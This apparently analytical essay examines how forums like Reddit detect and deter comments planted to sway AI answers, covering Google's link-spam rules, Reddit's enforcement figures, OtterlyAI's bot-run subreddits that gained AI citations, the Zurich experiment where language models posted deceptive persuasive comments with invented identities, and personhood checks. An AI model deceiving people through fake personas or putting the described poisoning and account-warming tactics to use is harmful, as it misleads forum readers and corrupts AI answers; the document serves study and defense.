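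A site that breaks Google's policy may rank lower in its search results or disappear from them, but its pages stay on the web. When a moderator removes a comment, the forum's own readers lose it too. Google also has to make such judgments because it ranks pages, whereas a forum can leave a comment where it is.

This is a difference of degree, because a business that disappears from Google may lose most of its customers. Since November 2025, the European Commission has been investigating Google's spam policy on pages that a site hosts for somebody else mainly because the site already ranks well. For searches in the European Economic Area, Google no longer demotes such pages by hand. It may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site, and owners can take disputes to mediation.

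### What Google learned from planted links

Google had the same problem with links long before AI answers. Its ranking systems treat a link as a kind of recommendation, so people plant links to make their sites rank higher. Honest links also raise a site's rank, as Google intends, so a rule against every link that did so would have made no sense.

Google's policy instead defines link spam as creating links "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings". Nobody can observe a purpose directly, so the policy lists practices that reveal it, such as paying for links, sending somebody a free product in return for a post with a link, and using software to create links automatically. In an example from a forum, "Paul" writes a friendly thank-you but signs it with the name of his pizza place and the words "san diego pizza best pizza san diego", which no ordinary customer would do.

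Google accepts paid links if the site marks them in the page's code, so that its systems don't treat them as independent recommendations. Google (2019) introduced separate labels for sponsored links and for links in user-generated content. As with the FTC's endorsement guides, the problem is hiding the payment. In July 2026, Google added a similar guideline about fake reviews and undisclosed incentives to its instructions for sites that want reviews to appear in search results.

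Google sometimes infers purpose because an innocent explanation is hard to believe. One of its policies covers buying an expired web address to exploit its reputation, for example by putting a casino page where an elementary school's site used to be. Google (2024) wrote that this "isn't something people accidentally do". The same announcement extended Google's rule on mass-produced pages to pages written by humans, so Google no longer had to prove that a machine had written them.

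Harder cases require several kinds of evidence. When Google's staff review pages that a site hosts for an outside company, they may consider the design, the quality, the stated author, and whether copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is necessary or sufficient. In one of Google's examples, a business publication hosts an unsigned article that links to a shop for CBD oils, doesn't disclose its commercial purpose, and copies its text from the seller. Google would probably act against that article, but not against a freelancer's signed cookery articles on a news site, although those also contain links that earn money. Both sets of pages could rank well, so their effect on the rankings doesn't distinguish them.

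A moderator could reason in the same way about undisclosed payments, automated posting, copied text, or a search phrase used in place of the normal sentence a diner would write. This would be harder for a moderator than for Google, because a one-line comment contains few such signs, while Google can examine links across the whole web.

Google also has a gentler response to planted links than deletion. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced a label called nofollow, which blog software could add automatically to every link in a comment. The comment stayed up, but its links earned no ranking credit. Google added that the label "isn't a negative vote" against the blog. By December 2022, Google was using a system called SpamBrain to find sites that bought links or existed to pass them on, and to cancel the credit (Google, 2022). Google warns site owners that they can't regain any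 ranking benefit from those links.

Google may be planning to treat bought recommendations in the same way. At a Google event in Sydney in May 2026, Google's Gary Illyes reportedly compared them to paid links, which its systems detect and ignore. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) took this from a LinkedIn post by Kenichi Suzuki, so it is a second-hand account and not a published policy.

The precedent has limits because a recommendation affects a language model through its words. Google can cancel a link's ranking credit and leave the comment for people to read, but a moderator can't remove a recommendation's effect on a model without removing the words themselves. Only the AI company can decide to give those words less weight.

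Cancelling the reward also didn't stop spam. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* observes that comment sections still filled with it, even where the links earned nothing. Detection was slow to develop. PPC Land traces it from early manual penalties, through the Penguin update in 2012, to SpamBrain's link detection ten years later.

### Forum rules that consider consequences

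Moderators do consider consequences in other areas. Vote manipulation is forbidden mainly because it influences later voters. *Upvotes and downvotes on Reddit and information cascades* (2024) describes a scientist who used several accounts to upvote his own comment and downvote somebody else's, which could create a gap of ten votes between them. Later readers might take this gap as evidence that his comment was better. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes an experiment with two versions of a platform. Opinions followed regular patterns when people couldn't see earlier ratings, but became either neutral or polarized when they could.

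Fake votes resemble retrieval poisoning, since a small planted signal changes many later judgments. But moderators don't have to show that fake votes changed anyone's mind. SAP's *Inauthentic Usage Policy*, which covers the software company's community site, forbids coordinated voting to manipulate someone's standing and using duplicate accounts for manipulation. It allows people to have multiple accounts if they don't misuse them. Five fake votes break such a rule even if the comment still ranks low and has far less effect than a permitted comment with a thousand real votes.

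Reddit has also begun to warn people who regularly upvote violent content. In its announcement, quoted in Lindsey Gamble's *Reddit Will Now Warn Users Who Upvote Content That Violates Its Policies*, Reddit justified the warnings by the votes' effect, explaining that they interfere with the way users normally push bad posts down and report them. But according to Malwarebytes' *Reddit will start warning users that upvote violent content*, Reddit also promised to check whether the author had edited the post after the vote, so that it wouldn't warn people who never saw the violent part. Since the vote promotes the post either way, this check makes sense only because Reddit also cares about what the voter knew.

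Reddit's 2015 harassment rule came closer to judging behavior by its effect. *Reddit anti harassment policy* reports that the rule covered sustained behavior that would make "a reasonable person" fear for their safety or conclude that Reddit wasn't a safe place to take part. A moderator could judge this from the messages, without measuring the victim's fear. A similar rule for AI, removing any comment that a reasonable person would expect to change an AI answer, would cover almost every clear and useful recommendation on a forum that AI systems often cite.

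Rules that describe effects broadly generally need to be narrowed. Discord's *Platform Manipulation Policy Explainer* (2024) defines platform abuse as activities that "disrupt or alter the experience of Discord users". Taken literally, this would cover harmless posts, such as a good joke. Discord makes the rule usable by naming particular kinds of conduct, such as sending unsolicited messages in bulk.

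Dangerous advice is the hardest comparison for the argument, because a moderator can remove it without finding any deceit. Someone who recommends mixing bleach and ammonia may sincerely believe that it cleans better, but the moderator should remove the comment because the mixture gives off poisonous gas. The moderator can recognize this danger from the words and some basic chemistry, and good cleaning advice doesn't have it. Influence on AI answers is different because good and bad advice both have it. If an AI system is already repeating the bleach comment, the moderator should act faster, but the danger is enough to justify removal either way.

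### Using effect to decide what to check

Moderators can't investigate every comment, so it makes sense to start with those that have the most effect on AI answers. A suspicious plug can do much more damage in a thread that AI systems retrieve for nearly half of the questions on a subject than in one they never retrieve. Reddit already considers reach when it judges its own work. In July 2026, it announced that better detection had reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% from a year earlier, The Star reported.

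Whether a large effect should also make a moderator accept weaker evidence is less obvious. Let p be the probability that a comment is planted, given everything the moderator knows about it, and let r be the number of AI answers it changes. If it is planted, each changed answer does harm h, and the comment does harm d to the forum's own readers. If it is honest, each changed answer does good b, and removing the comment costs its author and the forum's readers c. Removal then does more good than harm when

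p × (d + h × r) > (1 − p) × (c + b × r)

which is the same as

p / (1 − p) > (c + b × r) / (d + h × r)

Suppose wrongly removing an honest comment harms the forum twice as much as leaving up a planted one, so c is twice d. If the comment has no effect on AI answers, the moderator should be at least two-thirds sure it was planted before removing it. As r grows, the right-hand side approaches b/h. If a good answer helps about as much as a bad one hurts, the moderator still has to be at least 50% sure, however many answers the comment changes, because a larger effect increases both the harm from a planted comment and the good from an honest one.

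If only 2% of a forum's comments are planted, a comment's reach alone can't raise the probability that it was planted from 2% to 50%. The moderator needs evidence of deceit or manipulation, such as an undisclosed job, bought votes, or the same plug posted under several names.

The result changes when a bad answer does much more harm than a good answer does good. If the comment recommends an untested drug, h might be 50 times b. If it also changes enough answers, the required probability falls to about 2%, and the forum could defend removing every such recommendation, including the honest ones. This is one way to justify a ban like the one on r/biohackers. A bad restaurant tip usually leads only to a disappointing meal, so the moderators of r/austinfood would need much better evidence about who was behind it before removing it.

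## What accounts, votes and timing reveal

Two accounts can post the same sentence about tacos and have very different histories. One may have spent years posting about parking, plumbers and other everyday topics, while every comment from the other has praised the same restaurant. Reddit's staff don't have to rely on the wording, because they can compare these histories and check how each account signed up, which device it uses and what it votes for.

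### The evidence and who can see it

Reddit describes its detection systems only in outline, so the table covers evidence that platforms commonly use, not Reddit's actual checklist. Every item could also have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | What looks suspicious | Innocent explanation | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details | Dozens of accounts created in the same way within minutes | A teacher asks a class to join | Reddit's staff only |
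| Shared device or network | Supposed strangers post from one phone or office | A family, a dormitory or a library | Reddit's staff only |
| Posting rhythm | Comments at fixed intervals, day and night | Night shifts, or a permitted bot | Anyone who can see the account's history |
| Near-copies | The same text in several communities | Someone asks one question in three places | Staff across the site, moderators in their own subreddits |
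| Voting together | The same accounts keep upvoting the same comments | Regulars of a small forum like the same posts | Reddit's staff only |
| Naming one brand | An account recommends one product at every chance | A devoted fan | Anyone who can see the account's history |

Moderators can see a comment's score but not which accounts voted for it. In an older case, Bitcoin Magazine reported that a moderator called BashCo found odd voting patterns on a subreddit. BashCo thought something was wrong but said it was up to Reddit's administrators, who had more of the data, to prove manipulation.

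Votes are a good example of why staff need that data. If two people upvote posts at random, the average number of posts that both of them upvote is

expected shared votes = a × b / N

where a and b are the numbers of posts that each person upvotes and N is the number of posts they choose from. Two accounts that each upvote 50 out of 100,000 posts should share about 0.025 votes, so ten shared votes would be very hard to put down to luck. But people don't vote at random. If both accounts belong to regulars of a small subreddit with 200 posts, they should share about 12 votes without ever having heard of each other. Staff therefore have to compare accounts with others that read the same pages, and a moderator who sees only the totals can't do that.

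Repetitive posting also doesn't prove that an account is automated, because people do it by hand too, as Graham and Carlon (2026) point out in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*. A platform gets stronger evidence when several signs coincide. A dozen new accounts are much more suspicious if they share a network and all upvote the same plug.

### Reddit's enforcement figures

In July 2026, Reddit announced that it was catching about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day, revoking nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, and blocking 23 million views of spam. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, had already given the vote and view figures in June, according to PPC Land (2026), which also reports that Reddit was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day that spring.

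Reddit also announced that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%, but press reports differ on the period. The Star and Social Media Today compare the first quarter of 2026 with a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) compares it with the previous three months. The period matters because a 20% fall every quarter would compound to 59% over a year.

The 25,000 daily catches are a small part of Reddit's moderation. Reddit averaged about 12 million posts and comments a day in the second half of 2025, so the systems caught roughly one in 480. Reddit's staff and their software removed nearly 400,000 items a day over the same period, for all reasons, so the newer figure of 25,000 probably covers only some of the spam that Reddit removes.

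None of these figures show how much planted text Reddit missed. If people post 28,000 spammy items a day, catching 25,000 is an excellent result, but if they post 250,000, nine out of ten get through. According to The Star, Reddit said it was catching more because its tools had improved, not because spam had increased much. That may be right, but catches would also rise if spam had increased. The exposure figure also leaves out what Reddit missed, because Reddit can count views of a planted comment as exposure to spam only if it eventually identifies the comment as spam.

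One way to estimate the misses is to compare two detection methods that work independently, as biologists do when they catch, mark and recatch fish:

estimated total ≈ (found by method 1 × found by method 2) / found by both

Suppose Reddit's software finds 400 planted comments in a subreddit, the moderators find 200, and 80 are on both lists. The software found 40% of the comments the moderators found, so if it found the same share of all planted comments, the total is about 1,000. The two methods together found 520, which leaves about 480 undetected. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same comments, which is likely because subtle promotion from an ordinary-looking account is hard for both software and moderators to detect.

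It also matters how often moderation removes honest users' posts by mistake. Social Media Today reports that Reddit cut its false positives by more than 40%. Fewer honest users should therefore lose posts, but without the starting rate we can't tell how many still do. Engadget instead reports a reduction of the same size in users' exposure to harmful content.

### Four subreddits full of bots

OtterlyAI's experiment left almost every kind of evidence listed in the table. The firm gave its four subreddits different amounts of engagement and tracked how often AI systems cited them. If its bots met every target Tousseyn describes, they posted 3,600 comments and cast 4,200 upvotes on 240 threads in 60 days.

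The pattern was easy to spot even without Reddit's logs. The near-identical threads went up in all four subreddits on the same schedule. In one subreddit, they were supposed to collect 50 upvotes each and no comments, which rarely happens once with real readers, let alone 60 times in a row.

In June 2026, Reddit banned all four subreddits under Rule 2 without warning. The ban removed every thread and comment, including any that genuine members had posted. The subreddits had 1,485 subscribers between them. Only Reddit's staff could stop the experiment, because OtterlyAI ran the communities itself.

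Tousseyn attributes the ban to Reddit's detection of the bots. That is plausible, but someone at Reddit may instead have read about the artificial engagement in OtterlyAI's published study.

The ban came only after the subreddits had survived for the full 60 days and done what the firm wanted. Tousseyn reports that, after about 30 hours of management, they ranked sixth in AI citations in a comparison with 126 established subreddits. The number of citations is uncertain, because Tousseyn gives the total as 474 in one place and 3,740 in another. But AI systems clearly cited the threads before the ban and kept citing them for some weeks afterwards.

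Some delay is hard to avoid when a forum looks for patterns in votes and posts. A check at sign-up can stop an account before it posts anything, but evidence from votes or near-copies exists only after somebody has voted or posted several times. By then, an AI system may have retrieved the text. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the fastest AI platform cited a new article after about a day.

### The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview

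The University of Zurich experiment is more useful for judging detection, because the researchers disclosed how many accounts they used. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit with 3.8 million members, to test whether AI-written arguments could persuade people. Users there post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

Language models wrote the comments. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the system generated 16 possible replies to each post, and a language model chose the best. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers told the moderators they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The researchers broke the subreddit's rules by not telling the people they were arguing with that an AI had written the replies.

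Many of the comments included invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that begins with a man saying he was a victim of statutory rape at 15. Other accounts posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and as an employee of a domestic violence shelter.

The moderators counted about 1,700 comments. The archive that they later released contains 1,532, from 33 accounts.

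Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts in the first two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else while its owner can still use the site. Detection stopped 62% of the accounts, one of the few catch rates for Reddit where the total number of accounts is known, but the remaining 13 continued the experiment for months.

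Those 13 accounts each wrote only about one comment a day, in a subreddit that got about 7,000. The Washington Post gives their average as 10 to 15 posts a day, which must be the total for all of them, because 13 accounts that each posted 10 times a day would have written more than 15,000 comments in four months, and the archive has 1,532. The accounts also seldom commented in the same thread, since the archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads.

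It is not known why Reddit caught 21 accounts and not the rest. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, consider both faulty detection and deliberate inaction as possible explanations. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company had detected "many of these fake accounts" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*). He also said neither Reddit nor the moderators had known about the experiment beforehand (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Both statements can be true, because software can hide a suspicious account without anyone finding out who runs it.

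The experiment came to light because the researchers wrote to the moderators and confessed on March 17, 2025, after they had finished. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) describes more than a month of argument, in which the moderators asked the researchers to apologize and not publish the work, and the researchers refused. The moderators told the subreddit on April 26. Reddit then banned the remaining accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

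Patterns are easier to find with the whole archive. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 657 comments claimed a personal identity or experience, about 20 for each account. Somebody who read one account's comments together could have checked whether the claims could all be true of one person. Three quarters of the comments also appealed to outside sources such as laws or studies, whereas most human counter-arguments on r/changemyview make no claim to authority. The comparison is imperfect because the human figures come from earlier research, not from the same threads. Still, a moderator who would see nothing unusual in one comment that cites a study might become suspicious after seeing a hundred from the same account.

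Readers at the time apparently found the comments convincing. Publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account. Genuine users awarded these deltas, so a search for fake votes would not have found them. The accounts also promoted no product, so Reddit could not have detected them by looking for repeated praise of the same brand.

### Who recommends the knives?

Anyone can count brand names in public comments. Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, did so for six subreddits about knives in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* (Astroturfing means faking grassroots support.) Vijeh wanted to know whether a few accounts made an unusual share of the recommendations.

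The analysis covered 51,129 comments on 6,675 posts. A small language model identified the brand names. A search for phrases such as "should I buy" and "best knife" found the buying threads, where a recommendation is most likely to affect a purchase. Vijeh then scored the 987 authors who had written at least ten comments. Authors scored higher if more of their comments named a brand, and higher still if it was always the same brand. The top 5% consisted of 49 accounts.

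These accounts mention brands often, so they would write a sizable share of the recommendations by chance alone. To estimate that share, Vijeh left every brand mention in its thread and shuffled the authors' names among the mentions 1,000 times. An author who mentioned brands often still got many mentions, but chance determined whether they fell in buying threads.

| Brand mentions in buying threads | Written by the top 5% | Expected by chance |
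|---|---|---|
| All brands, first collection (about 800 mentions) | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| All brands, full collection (1,471 mentions) | 11.3% | 7.9% |
| One brand, full collection | 31% | 8% |

The first collection showed almost nothing because Vijeh's software had saved the threads too early. People add recommendations over a day or two, and Vijeh more than doubled the number of comments collected by returning to 3,607 older posts. A moderator who checks a buying thread in its first hour will also miss recommendations added later.

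Across all brands, the effect is real but modest. The 49 accounts wrote about 166 of the 1,471 mentions, compared with about 116 expected by chance.

The figure for the single brand is more striking, but part of the gap probably comes from the method. Vijeh selected accounts that keep naming one brand, and the shuffle then spread their names across every brand. The brand those accounts like best will look concentrated in this comparison, even if all the accounts are sincere. Among many brands, one is also likely to stand out by chance.

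Vijeh had written down in advance that a paid campaign should show, besides the concentration, young accounts and accounts that posted mostly about knives. The 49 accounts instead had histories that went back about 4.5 years and covered about 66 subreddits, the same as those of a comparison group.

An old account with a varied history is evidence against a crude campaign that uses new accounts, but it doesn't show that the poster is unpaid. Sellers of Reddit comments advertise accounts like this, so a paid account could look just as ordinary.

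Vijeh concludes that the data show concentration but not who paid for it. A devoted fan would produce the same numbers as a paid account, and so would an employee of the knife maker who posts in the evenings without disclosing the job. Other people can recompute the buying-thread figures from the published data, but they can't check the comparison of account histories because Vijeh sensibly withheld the usernames.

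### Hidden profile histories

In 2025 Reddit let users hide posts and comments from their profiles, which made it harder for ordinary readers to check an account's past. In August of that year, PPC Land reported that moderators were already seeing bot farms use the option and worried that coordinated accounts would become harder to find by hand.

Reddit itself can still see everything in a hidden profile, and its automated detection works whether a profile is visible or not. When Reddit introduced the option to hide profiles, it said that moderators would still see a user's full profile for 28 days after that person posted or commented in their subreddit. This lets them check whether a new arrival has been recommending the same supplement all over the site. If doubts about a comment arise several months later, they may no longer have that access.

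Readers lose more, because someone who wonders about a taco recommendation can no longer click the username to see whether the account has posted about anything else. Moderators depend on such readers for reports, and researchers like Vijeh also depend on public histories.

Honest people have good reasons to hide their posting histories, though. One is to avoid the kind of profiling done in the Zurich experiment, where a language model read people's histories and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so that other models could tailor arguments to them. Another is everyday privacy, since someone who asks about antidepressants in one subreddit and restaurants in another may not want strangers who read the restaurant question to find the one about antidepressants. A hidden profile is therefore weak evidence of planting, and a forum that treated it as proof would punish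 people for protecting their privacy.

### One comment from an established account

All of these methods need repetition, and a single comment doesn't supply any. Suppose that 2% of the accounts recommending restaurants on a forum are planted. A planted account names its restaurant in 60% of its recommendations, and an ordinary member names that restaurant in 10%. If an account's first n recommendations all name it, the odds that the account is planted are

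odds = (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.60 / 0.10)ⁿ

The probability that the recommendations are planted is 11% after one, 42% after two and 82% after three. A moderator who acts on the first comment will be wrong about eight times out of nine. Waiting for the third may make the moderator right most of the time, but it leaves the first two comments up in the meantime.

Devoted fans make planted accounts much harder to identify. Suppose another 2% of the accounts belong to people who love the restaurant and also name it in 60% of their recommendations. More comments help the forum distinguish both groups from everyone else, but not from each other, so the probability that an account is planted can never rise above 50%. That is too low to justify removing a comment if losing an honest one does twice as much harm as leaving a planted one up. To tell the two groups apart, the forum needs a different kind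 of evidence, such as a shared device or bought votes.

Conduct-based detection is therefore most useful against large campaigns, which it makes riskier and more expensive because each additional account or vote can expose the others. But in the Cornell simulation, one planted sentence was often enough to get a product into a report, and Vijeh found a vendor selling single Reddit comments for $9.99.

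The taco owner doesn't need a vendor. Suppose he has used the same account for six years, mostly to argue about football, and recommends his restaurant once. He doesn't vote for himself or ask his staff to. Even if Reddit's employees checked every log, he would look like a local customer who likes the restaurant. A business register lists him as the owner, but Reddit would have to know his name to look that up.

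## What a forum can change about who posts and how

Reddit can't use its logs to identify a restaurant owner who posts one comment about tacos from an ordinary account. But a forum can set conditions that apply before anyone posts. It can close a subject, require an older account, ask for proof that the poster is human, or make people disclose their connections to what they post about. These conditions also apply to a diner who posts the same comment.

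### Closing a subject

In late May 2026, r/biohackers banned regular posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved those topics to weekly threads. 404 Media reported the ban on June 3, about a week before it covered the Cornell study. The moderators based the ban on what they had seen on their own forum.

One moderator, quoted by PPC Land (2026), accepted that brands and the people they pay had always recommended products in comments, but was much more worried about agencies that work out which kinds of question AI systems favor. These agencies post a vague, popular question, such as "Is all the hype around Vitamin D actually worth it?" Sincere members reply because they all have opinions, and the agency then slips brand names in among their replies.

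Agencies also "warm up" accounts by posting on unrelated subjects before they promote anything, and some pay real people to post. The moderators had come to rely on recognizing patterns, and one told 404 Media that the risk of over-moderation was "very real". With a rule about subjects, they don't have to decide who is sincere. They also feared that users would be physically harmed, since researchers have tested some of these compounds only in animals, and teenagers were asking on the forum how to grow taller.

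A weekly thread gives moderators one place to watch. It may also make planted text harder for AI systems to find, because its general title matches a user's question less closely than a thread titled with that question would, and a new thread replaces it each week. In the Cornell simulation, one altered page could affect many answers because the agents kept retrieving it. Nobody seems to have tested whether weekly threads prevent such repeated retrieval.

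The ban leaves large gaps. A vendor can still recommend a peptide in the weekly thread, and the vitamin D question would be allowed because it isn't about peptides or hormones. Old threads also stay up, as PPC Land points out. ChatGPT has searched a subreddit for posts up to ten years old, so a plug from 2025 could gain influence if no new threads compete with it.

Honest members can no longer get a separate thread for their own question. Someone who has had a bad reaction to an injection has to ask in a thread full of other people's questions, where fewer members may notice the post. Later readers with the same problem will also find it harder to look up the answer.

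Neither the moderators nor Reddit appears to have published figures on the ban's effects. A drop in peptide posts would be weak evidence that the ban worked, because any ban on a subject reduces posts about it. A better test would compare AI answers about peptides from before and after the ban, including how often they cited the subreddit and which products they named.

### Minimum account age and standing

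Many subreddits accept posts only from accounts that have reached a certain age or karma score. Software can apply such a rule to every post without anyone reading it. The rule works well against someone who creates fifty accounts and tries to use them the same day.

It works less well against someone with a little money. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists what sellers charged on November 2.

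| What the seller offers | Price |
|---|---|
| New Reddit account | $0.093 |
| Account registered in 2022 | $0.555 |
| Custom comment from an aged account | $0.20 |
| Post from an account at least two months old with 500 or more karma | $15 |

These are advertised prices, and some of the accounts may not work or last. If they do work, a one-year minimum account age makes an honest newcomer wait a year but costs a buyer about 46 cents. That is less than 5 cents a comment if the account survives for ten comments.

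A karma requirement is more expensive to get around, judging by the $15 post. It also favors people who post often, whether or not they know the subject. A plumber who joins to answer one question about a boiler has no karma, while an agency's account may have earned plenty by posting jokes and pictures.

The rules r/opensource adopted in October 2026 are an unusually strict example. The moderators wanted to keep out AI-related software projects rather than planted recommendations, but the rules show how high barriers affect honest users. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that anyone posting a project needs an account at least a year old with "significant Reddit contributions". The project must also be at least a year old and have an existing community and roughly three or more contributors.

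One developer had maintained a package for nine years without using AI, and it had more than 300 stars on GitHub, but it no longer qualified because nobody else contributed to it. The moderators couldn't tell AI translation from AI writing, so they also told people who don't speak English to "find a different community". Another moderator of the subreddit publicly disagreed with that rule.

Exceptions could have softened these effects, but the moderators would need time to consider them. They expected about 20 requests a day and said they would permanently ban anyone who tried to post and then asked for an exception. Registered nonprofits can skip the project and account minimums if they get approval beforehand. A company with a marketing budget can meet most of the requirements more easily than a developer working alone.

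A forum can also set a minimum account age for something less important than posting. When Reddit let users hide their histories, one moderator proposed limiting the option to accounts at least a year old. The aim, as quoted by PPC Land (2026), was to "Increase the $ cost of bot farming". Honest newcomers could still post on their first day, but they couldn't hide their histories.

### Approval queues

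An approval queue holds a post back until a moderator has read it. Its main advantage over later removal is that search engines can't copy a planted post before the moderator rejects it.

Moderators can read every comment only on a small forum. During the Zurich experiment, r/changemyview received roughly 7,000 comments a day, which would take about 58 hours to read at 30 seconds each. If moderators read only comments from new accounts, and those made up 5% of the total, the work would fall to about three hours a day. But anyone could then avoid review by buying an older account.

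A moderator who reads the queue still can't tell the owner's sentence about tacos from the diner's, because the two look the same. But the moderator can ask, "Do you have any connection with this restaurant?" before approving the post. The owner then has to admit it, lie or give up. Some will lie, but after lying in answer to a direct question, they can't claim they didn't know the rule.

For honest users, the main drawback of requiring approval is delay. A restaurant recommendation that appears on Sunday doesn't help somebody who wanted dinner on Saturday. If approval is slow or unpredictable, people with something useful to add may stop posting, while people paid per comment have a reason to keep trying.

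### Checking that a person is there

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a plan for human verification on March 25, 2026. Most users will never see the check. If an account's activity suggests automation, Reddit may ask for confirmation that there is a person behind it, and it may restrict an account that doesn't pass. The company considered three kinds of proof:

- A passkey is a login credential kept on a phone, computer or security key. The user unlocks it with a physical action, such as a touch or a look at the camera. This suggests that a human was present, but one person can do it for many accounts.
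- World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, starts with a scan of the user's iris. A site then receives proof that the user is a distinct person, without a name.
- Government identification proves the most and reveals the most. Reddit called it the "least preferred" option and planned to use it only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

When Reddit began asking flagged accounts to verify that they were human, it used passkeys and Face ID and was still considering World ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Novaknown reported in November that flagged users could choose World ID as one of the methods, and that Reddit still didn't ask other accounts to verify. Reddit says it removes 100,000 bot accounts a day, but this doesn't show how well the check works, because the removals were already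 under way before Reddit announced it.

A passkey check slows a bot network only slightly if the operator is willing to complete the checks. If each one takes ten seconds, one person with a phone could clear 360 accounts in an hour. The check is a bigger obstacle to software that runs unattended.

The check also does not screen for AI-written text. Huffman said in an interview that he wants to know whether a human is using Reddit "regardless of the tooling", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*. An agency employee could therefore have a chatbot write fifty plugs, post them personally and still pass.

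Novaknown argues that the University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview would have passed human verification, because a researcher was behind each of them. That is probably right for passkeys. But the accounts would not all have passed World ID if Reddit had allowed only one account per person, since the researchers began with 34 accounts.

Honest users worry about being flagged by mistake. PPC Land describes one who lost an Instagram account that way and couldn't recover it even by sending videos of herself. Reddit also plans to count users' reports, and even comments calling someone a bot, as evidence. A group that dislikes someone's opinions could therefore try to trigger a check by making such accusations together. A passkey prompt would be a small nuisance for most victims, but someone without a suitable device could lose the account.

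### Digg's bot problem

Digg, a link-sharing site that was popular before Reddit, reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed two months later. It had planned to combine several signals to judge whether a user was genuine. In a letter quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers arrived within hours because Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough."

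The letter is first-hand evidence that bots can overwhelm a new forum, but it also explains a business failure, and bots are easier to admit than a lack of interest. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Mezzell also blamed the company's failure to find a market against established platforms. Reddit should be able to withstand more bots than a new site because it has more real members to outvote them. Digg has since returned as an aggregator of AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

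Before the relaunch, Digg had considered asking people to prove that they owned a product before they joined or posted in some of its communities. This would be a more useful check on recommendations than proof of being human, because a bot network promoting headphones would have to buy a pair or forge a receipt for every account. But a company can give its paid reviewers free headphones, and its employees probably own a pair already. The rule would also shut out honest owners who had thrown away the receipt and anyone who wanted advice before buying.

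### One account per person

A forum could limit each person to one account without learning anyone's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves only that its holder is a person. An issuer, such as a government, would check each applicant offline and give each person at most one credential. It might offer one to everyone with a tax number.

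When the holder joins a forum, their device proves that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum sees a pseudonym that the holder uses only there. If the holder tries to join again, the forum can recognize that the credential has already been used and refuse. Other sites and the issuer can't connect the pseudonym to anything else the holder does, even if they share their records.

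The limit on accounts is simple to write down. If a campaign has *n* willing people and the forum accepts credentials from *m* issuers, then

number of accounts ≤ n × m

With one issuer, the Zurich researchers would have needed 34 people for their 34 accounts, and OtterlyAI would have needed 50 people to give a thread 50 upvotes. This would make it much harder to buy votes at two cents each.

It would limit the number of comments much less. The Zurich accounts wrote about 13 comments a day in total, which one person could easily post from one account. But the comments would all appear in one account's history, where contradictory personal stories would be easier to notice.

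This scheme would also make bans harder to evade. At present, someone banned for planting posts can buy another account for about 56 cents. Under the scheme, they would have to get a credential from another accepted issuer or borrow someone else's.

People may be willing to rent out their verified identities. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) notes that participants in Idena, an earlier system that verified people with tests held at the same time, rented their keys to "puppeteers". The paper proposes verifying people with the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer their residents. An issuer would check a person's wallet once and give them a limited supply of anonymous tokens, and their browser would spend one at each site. The limit isn't secure yet, because it depends on a wallet that allows each person only one pseudonym with the issuer.

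Coverage is also limited. Porcelli reports that World said it had verified about 18 million people. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. Even if everyone World had verified used Reddit every day, accepting only World ID would exclude about 85% of Reddit's daily users. The European wallets wouldn't help Americans who want to post.

Adler and colleagues recognize that credentials could harm access and free expression, and could give issuers and websites more power. A strict limit of one account per person would also take away the second account that many people keep for private questions. A forum could reduce these problems by making the credential optional and marking the accounts that have one, but readers might then distrust all the other accounts.

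### Why a human can still plant text

Proof of personhood is aimed at people who pretend to be several people and at bots that pass as people. The taco owner is a real person with one account, so he would pass an iris scan as easily as the diner. An agency employee who praises a client's restaurant would pass too. The owner and the employee are both misleading readers about their interests, which proof of personhood doesn't check.

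A stronger check of the same kind wouldn't help. Privacy-minded users can accept a personhood credential because it reveals only that the holder is a person, so it can't show who employs them. Porcelli similarly points out that a person can vouch for a page that a machine wrote.

Reddit would need the taco restaurant owner's legal name to identify him, employment records to find the waiter, and payment records to find the paid reviewer. These records would still miss the owner's sister, who writes a comment as a favor. To find every planted comment, Reddit would have to collect a great deal of information about every diner who posts.

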